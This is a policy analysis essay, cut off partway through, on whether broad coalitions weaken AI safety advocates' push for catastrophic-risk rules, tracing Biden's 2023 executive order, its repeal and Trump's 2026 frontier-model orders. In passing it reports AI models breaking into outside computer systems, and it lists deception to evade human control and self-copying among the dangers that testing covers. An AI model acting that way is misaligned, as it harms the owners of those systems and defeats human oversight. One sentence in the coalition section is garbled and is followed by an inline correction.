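# Do broad coalitions dilute catastrophic-risk priorities? The worry among AI safety advocates, tested against the record

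## What the worry is and who holds it

People who press for laws on artificial intelligence (AI) fall roughly into two camps. AI safety advocates care first about catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or the loss of human control, for example through a bioweapon designed with AI's help or a system that escapes oversight. AI ethics advocates care first about harm that AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Both camps want more regulation than most AI companies do, so they seem like natural allies. But some AI safety advocates fear that if they join a broad coalition that also includes groups focused mainly on children, jobs or online content, they will lose the action on catastrophic risk that they joined to get.

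The division between AI safety and AI ethics is real but not sharp. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve research conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same camp. Yet 51% of the authors with at least two papers had work that matched both lists of keywords. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe the stereotypes of the two camps and then challenge them. They trace much of the quarrel to one factual disagreement, over how likely AI is to ever escape human control, and note that the two sides support many of the same policies.

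AI ethics advocates have their own crowding-out worry. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit long focused on existential risk, published an open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, asking AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Bristow and colleagues recount that other researchers objected that the letter put speculative dangers ahead of harms the industry was already causing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out this objection as a formal argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harm because it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and lets companies frame the discussion around the future. The paper then questions whether the talk causes those effects. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), Loi, Müller and Spielkamp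 of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch make a milder version of the objection. They say that they take long-term risks seriously but that "superintelligence" gets outsized attention while existing models already need governing.

For legislation, the distinction that matters is between frontier-only bills and package bills. A frontier-only bill mainly regulates the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and mainly for catastrophic risk. Laws usually define these models by the computation used to train them or by their developer's revenue. A package bill combines frontier rules with other subjects, such as bias, child safety, copyright or jobs. A broad coalition does not have to produce a package bill. In 2024, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed California's SB 1047, a frontier-only bill. *SB 1047*, an account of the campaign on the blog Astral Codex Ten,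 describes the union as willing to back almost any law against AI, however distant from its own concerns.

### Three claims inside one worry

Advocates tend to voice the worry as a single complaint about dilution, but it combines three claims, about bills, effort and parties. Any one of them could be true while the others are false.

The claim about bills is that packages grow until someone cuts the frontier rules to save the rest, or until the whole package is too overloaded to pass. The sharpest account comes from *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, an autumn 2025 essay by Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI politics. Leicht imagines a "Christmas tree" bill, one that lawmakers have hung with provisions for many interests, in which child safety or jobs supplies the public support and the frontier rules ride along. Leicht argues that a rich opponent cannot kill such a bill, because voters care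 too much about its main subject, but can get single clauses removed that few voters would miss. The opponent Leicht had in mind was Leading the Future, a political spending group that investors and executives in the AI industry had launched with $100 million. If the bill were close to passing and dropping a frontier clause would bring the industry on board, Leicht sees few reasons to think a union or a child safety group would risk its own law to keep that clause.

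The same essay explains why an alliance that is good at blocking legislation may be poor at passing it. In 2025 very different groups joined to oppose a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, a form of preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. They agreed easily because the ban threatened every group's favoured policy. They have no such shared interest in a specific rule for frontier developers. Leicht proposed a bargain between AI safety advocates and the industry, with some preemption in exchange for narrow federal frontier rules, and warned that adding language about current harms would make the industry less willing to agree. The worry is therefore that additions can stop a bill from passing as well as dilute its catastrophic-risk provisions.

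The claim about effort concerns political capital, the limited money, staff time, allies and lawmakers' goodwill that a group can spend. If most members of an alliance care about bias or content, its meetings and favours will gradually go to those issues without anyone deciding that they should. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety in 2021, gave a blunt version of this argument in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late-2025 article in Transformer, which covers AI policy. Nguyen expected passionate people with a bad understanding of the situation to overwhelm any alliance with broader anti-AI groups, and cited data centres' water use as an example of a subject on which the two sides could not agree about the facts.

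The worry about parties is that voters and politicians will come to see catastrophic risk as one party's issue. In the United States, many conservatives regard work on bias and content moderation as a project of the left, so rules for frontier AI could lose Republican votes if they became associated with it. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, told Transformer that climate change had become polarised in this way and that AI had to avoid the same outcome "at all costs". PauseAI US nonetheless welcomes people with any concern about AI, as long as they accept its proposed solutions. So a person can worry about polarisation and still want a broad coalition, provided that its public message stays bipartisan.

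### The quarrel over a word

In March 2024, the worry surfaced in a dispute over the term "AI safety." Reed Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, on the news site Semafor, that the term had stretched to cover everything from human extinction to algorithmic bias and the ethnic diversity of AI-generated pictures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had been warning about extinction for more than a decade, wanted one name for the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for making sure that banks' AI systems grant loans fairly. He argued that different problems need different thinking and that a shared label makes this harder. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, similarly advised people worried about deepfakes to use that word.

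Yudkowsky also said that most people who work on AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk, and guessed that they were now broadening every term for the subject in order to kill efforts against it. The article contains no evidence for the guess about motive, but the accusation does show how little trust there was to build a coalition on.

Others in the article worried about partisanship. Someone who had attended a panel of the committee that advises the White House on AI told Albergotti that the wider definition lumped content moderation, an inherently political subject, together with preventing bioweapons, which was not political. The attendee feared that AI safety would become another name for what conservatives call "woke AI". Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, reacted in the way the attendee feared, complaining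 that the confusion of terms served people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

Albergotti's own argument rested on a comparison with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American agency that protects workers from physical harm. Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the agency also had to prevent discrimination at work, retrain people who had lost their jobs, check the safety of every product and cut carbon emissions. No agency or profession could do all that, Albergotti argued, and the people who guard against nuclear accidents and bioweapons should not decide how diverse a chatbot's pictures are. Combining the tasks would also expose all of them to "toxic political discourse". Albergotti was not an AI safety advocate. The same column describes AI as a form of automation and truly intelligent software as something that might arrive one day.

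The comparison is a good argument against giving one office every task. It is a weaker argument against coalitions or packages, since a legislature can put several subjects in one bill and assign each to a different agency. Yudkowsky's point about names is limited in the same way, because two groups can keep separate names for separate problems and still support the same law.

Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Albergotti that the broad meaning of safety came first. She said academic researchers had used it when they first defined the problem of safe algorithmic systems, as had the trust-and-safety teams at technology companies that built on their work. In her account, the British government tried to narrow the term in late 2023, when it announced an AI Safety Institute for technical questions about future advanced systems. In a speech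 that same weekend, the American vice president kept the broader meaning, including the mental health of young people, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers.

Albergotti and Nelson may both be right about the past, each about a different community. Roytburg and Miller trace one line of research to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and a separate one to critical theory and the social study of technology. People in both had reason to think that "safety" was theirs. Nelson's remark that the issues in the vice president's speech "all have some bipartisan support" matters more here. If that is right, broadening a coalition does not by itself push its cause to the left. The effect depends on which issues are added, and chatbots that harm teenagers are a very different issue politically from the demographics of AI-generated pictures.

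Aguirre's institute later backed a broad coalition. On 4 March 2026, an alliance of faith groups, unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations ratified 33 principles for AI, according to the institute's announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). The supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. In his statement for the occasion, Aguirre cited harm to children, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few billionaires. The declaration can be read as consistent with the advice of 2024, since it lists its concerns one by one. But it still combines many causes, and its signatories come from both right and left, which one would not expect from the worry about parties, at least in its simple form.

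### Leicht's case against a movement

In September 2025, Leicht made the fullest argument for the worry in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, urging funders and policy organisations to keep away from efforts to build a popular movement around AI safety.

The worry starts with the mixed motives of the people who would join a broad coalition. Most public support for regulating AI does not come from arguments about loss of control, so organisers would have to draw on what people already feel about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies. To fit those feelings, their message would have to be simple.

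Leicht also argues that nobody yet knows which laws would do most to prevent a catastrophe, and that the answer changes as the technology does. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or around a legal threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, would have been defending an unworkable demand by 2025. Small groups of experts can replace one demand with another, but in a mass movement a change of goal feels like betrayal and leads to splits. Leicht compares this to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. Its one fixed demand held together people with very different motives, but they could not easily be moved on to anything else afterwards.

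A movement can survive a change of demands if it has a visible measure of success. Road safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because anyone can check whether each new demand reduces deaths. There is no such measure for a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent wins may even increase that risk, such as companies no longer releasing their most advanced models and only using them internally, which looks like caution.

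These other problems would leave the movement open to capture. Without a stable demand or a way to measure progress, its leaders would struggle to tell members what to do next, while members could find ready answers in easier, related causes (hostility to corporations, bias, the environment). Leicht expected those causes to take over, especially before a populist presidential election in 2028. Lawmakers would meanwhile learn that they could satisfy the movement with any law that sounded like AI regulation, whether or not it addressed catastrophic risk.

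Leicht's argument depends mostly on its middle steps. By Leicht's own account, mixed motives did not harm the Leave campaign, so they are dangerous only where the demand has to change and nobody can measure progress. Critics can point to PauseAI, which has a fixed demand and tests members on whether they accept it. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that when Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, addressed a mixed crowd in London in February 2026, he listed everything the marchers disagreed about and then the two words they shared, "slow down". Leicht could answer that "slow down" is a slogan, and that a law needs a threshold, which will go out of date. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote a report on AI activism for the research group Social Change Lab, takes a position somewhere in between. Rogers told Transformer that the climate movement's patchwork of groups works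 because all of them want to slow and reverse warming, but wondered whether the AI groups could ever settle on one goal.

Leicht also argues mostly from analogy. The essay's main case from AI politics is the proposed ban on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to strike in the summer of 2025. That was a victory for a very mixed set of opponents. Leicht argues that senators believed the opposition was spontaneous, and that a movement with visible funders would have spoiled the effect. This may be right, but it is an argument about money and authenticity, and it would apply just as well to a movement that talked only about extinction.

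Leicht still wants AI safety advocates to have allies, but as separate groups that each have one issue or constituency, such as workers, artists worried about copyright, or young people. The model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that had made progress with legislation on child sexual abuse material. A group with one narrow cause is hard for another cause to capture, and if it embarrasses itself, the damage does not spread to AI safety organisations. Such groups can still lend their political influence case by case.

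This advice is in tension with Leicht's *AI & Child Safety*, an essay from the same season, which argues that narrow fixes such as age limits and parental controls would waste a rare political opening. It says policymakers should use the public's alarm over teenage suicides to open a wider debate about how powerful AI systems influence people. But a single-issue child safety group has every reason to accept the narrow fix and stop there. The two essays are compatible only if someone outside those groups can direct the momentum they create, and *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* doubts that AI safety advocates have the leverage to do so. By July 2026, in *The Flood*, Leicht was criticising the alliance that had actually formed for tying AI safety groups to partners who would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow frontier rules.

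### The astronomer who tweets about zoning

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar but distinct argument. It opens with an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035, but who posts about zoning reform between television interviews. Viewers, the essay suggests, would begin to doubt the asteroid. It separates "load-bearing" politics, which AI safety cannot avoid because it is the mission (rules on computing power, licensing, treaties), from "hobby" politics, which is everything else. It argues that every hobby opinion an advocate voices reduces the credibility of the whole movement.

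The essay's examples of hobby politics are the Middle East, immigration, feminism and housing in San Francisco. Its target is the stray commentary of prominent people in AI safety, and little of it concerns working with ethics groups on AI laws. Its three rules are also about conduct. Organisations should make no endorsements and hold no institutional opinions outside AI safety, people in public-facing roles should keep quiet about their other causes, and the movement should cultivate champions in both parties. An AI safety group could follow all three and still join a child safety group in supporting a package bill.

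The essay's account of climate change is the part that bears on coalitions. Climate campaigners had a universal message, and the issue still became partisan. The essay gives three reasons: industries that stood to lose spent decades and billions presenting it as a pet cause of the left, the remedies resembled things the left already wanted, and activists took up the other causes of the day, which confirmed what sceptical Republicans already suspected. Only the third reason concerns breadth. The first two would threaten even a frontier-only bill that had no allies, because such a bill would also regulate rich companies and sound like something the left would want.

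In the comments, one reader argued that keeping away from the left had been a damaging mistake because it left safety-minded people free to join AI companies and help them race each other. Another replied that much of the left regards AI as a scam, so an alliance would tie AI safety to people who reject its premise that AI will transform the world. This reader added that an alliance with the left might also alienate Republicans who had voiced serious concern about AI, including Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn.

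### The reply: last on the list

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* answered Leicht directly in spring 2026. In a 2025 poll by the group Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, while job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked fairly high. Advocates who fear that a coalition will push catastrophic risk off the agenda assume that it is already there, and the article suggests that it may need allies to get there at all. Extinction was also the least mobilising of the AI harms that researchers tested in a British trial, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

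Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, gave Transformer a political argument for broad coalitions. McCoy argued that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the organised constituencies that turn up will shape what it passes. In McCoy's view, people worried about extinction will never match the industry's money on their own, so they need the political power of people who are already angry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the general public, called those subjects "side roads" to the same destination and said that AI safety advocates who refuse to take them are getting nowhere as it is.

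The London march of February 2026 is a small test of the idea. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that focuses on AI's existing harms. Transformer put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, against a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer, and *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the day a great success of coalition building between two historically opposed interests. Many of the marchers wanted to talk about water use and stolen artwork. So the alliance brought people out, and they brought their own causes, as both sides of the argument would have predicted. But a march has no clauses to cut, so it is weak evidence of what happens to a bill.

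What strikes me as odd is wrong for this dispute to hide: Leicht and McCoy start from the same fact.

[Correction: the line just above came out garbled and should be deleted. The section continues here.]

Leicht and McCoy both start from the fact that few voters put catastrophic risk first. McCoy concludes that AI safety advocates need partners. Leicht concludes that they would be the weakest partner in any coalition, and that their clause would be dropped when the bargaining gets hard. Which of them is right depends on how often frontier rules survive as part of a package and how badly they do on their own.

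### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that a frontier-only bill has a 20% chance of passing. Suppose that a package containing the same frontier rules has a 50% chance, because more groups are pushing for it. Both figures are invented. Let *s* be the chance that the frontier rules are still in the package if it passes. The package then turns them into law with probability 0.50 × *s*, and it beats the narrow bill only if

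0.50 × *s* > 0.20, that is, *s* > 0.40.

If the rules have a 60% chance of surviving in the package, they have a 30% chance of becoming law, and the package is the better choice. If they have a 30% chance of surviving, their chance of becoming law falls to 15%, and the narrow bill is better despite its poor odds. The break-even chance of survival is the narrow bill's chance of passing divided by the package's, so an advocate should accept a greater risk of the rules being cut when the narrow bill is less likely to pass.

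The two chances are not independent. A package may have a 50% chance of passing only because its sponsors are free to drop the frontier rules. If they refuse to drop them, the chance that the rules stay in the package rises to 100%, but the chance of passage falls, perhaps to 30%. That would still be better than 20%, though a fall to 10% would be worse. What matters is the chance that the package passes with the rules in it, and Leicht's two dangers, losing the rules and losing the whole bill, both reduce that chance.

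The sum leaves out a good deal:

- **Weakened text.** Rules can survive in name only. If they survive 60% of the time but bargaining removes half their value, the package is worth 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.15 of a full-strength law, less than the narrow bill's 0.20.
- **Later bills.** Sponsors can try again. Two independent attempts at 20% give a 36% chance that at least one succeeds, which raises the break-even point against a single package to 72%. Packages can come back too, and a law that passes may either prepare the ground for a stronger one or persuade lawmakers that they have dealt with the subject.
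- **Partisan effects.** If a package makes catastrophic risk look like one party's cause, it lowers the odds of every later frontier bill, and that cost appears nowhere in the comparison.

### What would count as evidence

Successive drafts of a package provide the best evidence on the claim about bills. The claim gains support if frontier rules appear in an early draft and are cut before passage while the child safety or copyright provisions stay, particularly if negotiators say they cut the rules to win votes. It also gains support if a package fails over a dispute on another subject when its frontier rules had the votes to pass alone. Package laws that pass with strong frontier rules count against the claim. Frontier-only bills that fail also count against it, because most bills fail, and a package's failure proves little unless a narrower bill would have done better.

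Evidence on political capital would come from budgets, staffing, lobbying disclosures and advertising. The amounts matter more than the shares, because a group that halves the share of its effort going to frontier rules but doubles its total effort thanks to new allies does as much work on those rules as before. The claim holds only if work on catastrophic risk actually falls, or if lawmakers use up their goodwill on a bias or content bill and then decline to take up a frontier one. Partners who use their own political capital on frontier rules, as the actors' union did for SB 1047, are evidence against it. Experiments can test the related question of whether hearing about one kind of harm makes the public care less about another.

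Partisan coding should be visible in who sponsors bills, how the parties vote, and whether the gap between Republican and Democratic voters widens after catastrophic risk is linked with other causes. A widening gap alone would not show that the coalition caused it, since industry spending or a president's position could also widen it. If frontier-only bills split the parties just as badly, the coalition is not to blame. Packages with Republican sponsors would count against the claim, as would experiments in which adding a second subject to a frontier bill does not change Republican support.

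## President Biden's 2023 executive order and its repeal

Executive Order 14110 is the strongest evidence for the claim about parties. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. It combined the first federal requirements for developers of frontier models with measures on discrimination, jobs, consumer protection and privacy. Donald Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so the frontier requirements lasted less than fifteen months.

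### What Biden ordered

The frontier rules in *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) cover "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. The order lists three ways a model might do this: by making it far easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by automating powerful cyberattacks, or by evading human control through deception.

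Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from every company developing such a model or planning to. Companies had to disclose their training plans and how they protected the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until official testing guidance came out, the reports had to include the results of any tests of whether the model could help someone make a bioweapon, find and exploit software flaws, influence real events or copy itself.

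Pending a better definition from the Commerce Department, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Biden relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry and collect information from it for national defence.

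The rest of the order ranged more widely. Biden told the Attorney General to report on AI in sentencing, parole, prisons and predictive policing. The Labor Department had to publish guidance on discrimination in hiring by federal contractors, and advice for employers on job losses and staff monitoring. Housing officials had to address tenant-screening software, and the Education Department had to produce an AI toolkit for schools. One of the order's eight guiding principles was "advancing equity and civil rights", and under that heading Biden cited his earlier order on racial equity. Republicans could point to this text to link AI rules with the left's diversity policies.

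This breadth did not weaken the frontier rules. They were the strictest demands on private companies in the order, which mostly directed federal agencies to write guidance or reports. But Biden needed no votes to issue the order, so nobody could bargain the frontier rules away. The next president could also cancel it without a vote.

The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department announced the same week, had a similarly wide mandate. Officials expected the institute, part of the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to test frontier models and to write technical guidance on privacy, algorithmic discrimination and watermarks for AI-generated content. Its best-known work was narrower. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before release, and the tests it later published dealt mostly with biology, cyberattacks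 and software engineering.

### Two kinds of objection

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel the order and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. In July 2024 the Republican Party added repeal to its platform, arguing that the order "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology.

That sentence contains two complaints. The complaint about left-wing ideas fits the order's sections on equity and civil rights, but it can hardly apply to a requirement that companies report where their computing clusters are. The complaint about innovation applies most to that reporting rule, because it put duties directly on developers.

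Some critics opposed the reporting rule for reasons unrelated to equity. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, called the order a "red tape wishlist" and argued that it would keep new competitors out of the market. In March 2024, a Republican-controlled House subcommittee held a hearing, "White House Overreach on AI", where critics argued that Biden had stretched an emergency law to regulate a commercial technology without asking Congress. That objection would have applied equally to an order that relied on the same law but covered only frontier AI.

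The repeal and the documents that followed it do not show which complaint counted for more. Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in a single document. In its preamble he criticised diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy but did not mention AI. The AI order is item (ggg) on the list, according to Counsel Stack, an online edition of federal law. Three days later Trump signed a second order, in which he called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). In the accompanying fact sheet, the White House complained of "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies.

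Officials' next actions separate the two objections better. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which required agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI. One of its examples was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, the kind of picture that had featured in the Semafor dispute over the word "safety". The order dealt only with government purchasing and did not affect the testing of frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

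On the same day, the administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that the plan also called for investment in AI control and interpretability. The administration also wanted the government "at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models". It was removing equity work from federal AI policy while asking for more frontier testing.

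### What the safety institutes dropped

The British and American safety institutes changed in a similar way in 2025. When Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, ministers said it would explore every risk, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It kept its work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and added a team on criminal uses of AI such as fraud and child abuse imagery.

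A Labour government made that change, so it was not simply the work of Republicans. American influence is easy to suspect, though, because three days earlier Vice President JD Vance had told an AI summit in Paris that he was not there to talk about AI safety.

Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had rewritten its agreement with the AI Safety Institute's outside research partners. NIST had removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", dropped work on labelling AI-generated content, and asked the partners to reduce "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

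CSIS treats both renamings as signs that the idea of AI safety had faded from official language. The word "safety" did fade, but the institutes lost their work on bias, fairness and online content, while the testing most relevant to catastrophic risk continued. Leicht had expected everyone else to sacrifice the frontier rules in a package. Instead, the new government in Washington cut the ethics work because it disliked that work more. The frontier side did lose its only compulsory element, since CAISI could ask companies for access to a model but could not demand a report.

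### Would a frontier-only order have survived?

If Biden had signed the reporting rule by itself, with no mention of equity, Trump could not have campaigned against it as a vehicle for left-wing ideas. The rule only required a handful of very rich companies to file reports, so few voters would have heard of it, and a new president might have left it alone for a while out of indifference.

Other decisions by the same administration make this less likely. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, Biden's Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of advanced AI chips and of the weights of the largest closed models, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The rule was about national security and contained nothing on equity. Trump's officials abandoned it in May 2025, calling it a burden on American innovation. The comparison is imperfect, because that rule threatened chip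 sales and annoyed allied governments, which a reporting duty would not have done.

In June 2025, Trump amended Biden's last cybersecurity order instead of revoking it. He cut some parts, including plans for digital identity documents, and kept much of the rest. He could have done the same with Order 14110 by cutting the sections on civil rights and keeping the reports on weapons and cyberattacks. He may have revoked the whole order because he objected to the reporting duty itself, or because the order had become such a symbol during the campaign that he could not be seen to keep any of it. Only the second explanation supports the worry about partisan coding.

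The best test came in May 2026, when Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models drafted by his own staff. The order was very unlikely to contain a section on racial equity, but he still called off the signing. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a law firm's briefing, gives the reason as concern that the order could hurt American competitiveness. binarybreakaway (2026), in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, dates the decision to 21 May and quotes Trump as not wanting to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI. This was the 2024 platform's complaint about innovation without its complaint about left-wing ideas, and it was enough by itself to stop an order, at least for twelve days.

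An order limited to binding requirements on frontier AI would probably also have been repealed in 2025, though perhaps not on President Trump's first day in office. The equity sections made repeal easier to justify to the public and may have hastened it, but there is no good evidence that repeal depended on them.

### Frontier oversight returns under Trump

Anthropic's Mythos model changed the administration's position. In April 2026 the company restricted the model's release because it could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. According to CSIS, this led the White House to explore, for the first time under Trump, government review of the most capable systems before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a process that would allow models to be released only "after they've been proven safe". CAISI, which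 already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release.

Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It addresses some of the same issues as Biden's frontier AI rules but requires much less of developers.

| | Biden's Order 14110 (October 2023) | Trump's Order 14409 (June 2026) |
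|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No |
| Which models? | Those above 10^26 training operations, until the Commerce Department set another test | Those that the director of the National Security Agency designates after classified tests of their cyber abilities |
| What does the government get? | Reports on training plans, security and red-team results | Access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners |
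| Which dangers? | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| What else is in the order? | Civil rights, workers, consumers, privacy, education and more | Government cybersecurity, prosecution of crimes committed with AI |

Trump also included a clause stating that nothing in the frontier section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. Biden's rule had required only reports, so the clause does not strictly rule out a return to that requirement. The administration was also prepared to use compulsion by other means. Ten days after the order, according to CSIS, it used export controls to block anyone who was not a US citizen from using the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable.

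Officials finished the details of the voluntary scheme in August but had still not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then the companies' models had been breaking into outside computer systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet" as the background to the accord that followed. On 29 September Trump gathered the heads of the leading companies at the White House to sign the one-page document, which he called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, by then part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members.

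On the same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The task force he created in October to coordinate federal policy is therefore called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The members adopted a charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for their work. According to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026), their first decision was to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and the control and accountability of models. These subjects closely resemble the three dangers Biden listed in his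 definition of a dual-use foundation model.

On 3 December the SI Force met the six signatories and agreed dates with them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the timetable. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have an internal team that monitors model safety, an external auditor, and a published plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the controls should make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". All of this is still voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

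CAISI, the government's AI testing center, has meanwhile lost some of its independence. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

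### How long the partisan label lasted

Trump issued his own order on frontier models a little over sixteen months after revoking Biden's. He took up catastrophic risk three times in 2026, with that order, an accord and a task force, apparently without a backlash from his party. This should have been harder for a Republican president if the equity sections of Biden's order had made catastrophic risk a lasting Democratic cause.

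People who share the worry can reply that Trump returned to the subject only once it had been separated from equity and renamed. Order 14409 partly supports this. It has nothing on civil rights, workers or privacy, and its new vocabulary suggests that the old words were still politically charged. But the timing does not fit well. By the summer of 2025 the administration had already removed the equity work from federal AI policy and dropped "safety" from the institute's name. Trump then issued no new order on testing frontier models for nearly a year, while he pursued other things, including a December 2025 order against state AI laws. He acted after Mythos showed what a frontier model could do to the world's software, and again after models had broken into other people's systems, and those events explain his return better than the rebranding does.

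Some of the hostility toward mandatory rules and particular people remains. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance, at the signing of the accord, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Basu describes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, as a bogeyman for Trump's movement, though Amodei also signed the accord.

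The Democratic side did not respond by taking the opposite view. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, as calling it "good news" that Trump had "finally acknowledged AI poses a real threat". Sanders then complained that the order was voluntary and did almost nothing. On this evidence, the main dispute in 2026 was whether government should compel companies to act, and a frontier-only bill would face it too.

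AI develops so quickly that a label can do damage even if it fades within a year and a half. When Mythos appeared in April 2026, Biden's reporting duty had been gone for fifteen months, so the White House had to rely on voluntary agreements with companies. Trump has not restored the duty.

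## Narrow bills that failed: California's SB 1047 and two bills in Congress

Unlike Biden's frontier rules, California's SB 1047 needed legislators' votes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024, and it dealt almost entirely with catastrophic risk. By the end of August both houses of the legislature had approved it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. One of his stated reasons was that it covered too little. A bill this narrow should have had an easier time than most if breadth is what sinks frontier rules.

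### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model, meaning trained it further on new data, took on the same duties if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could revise the two computing thresholds every year, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

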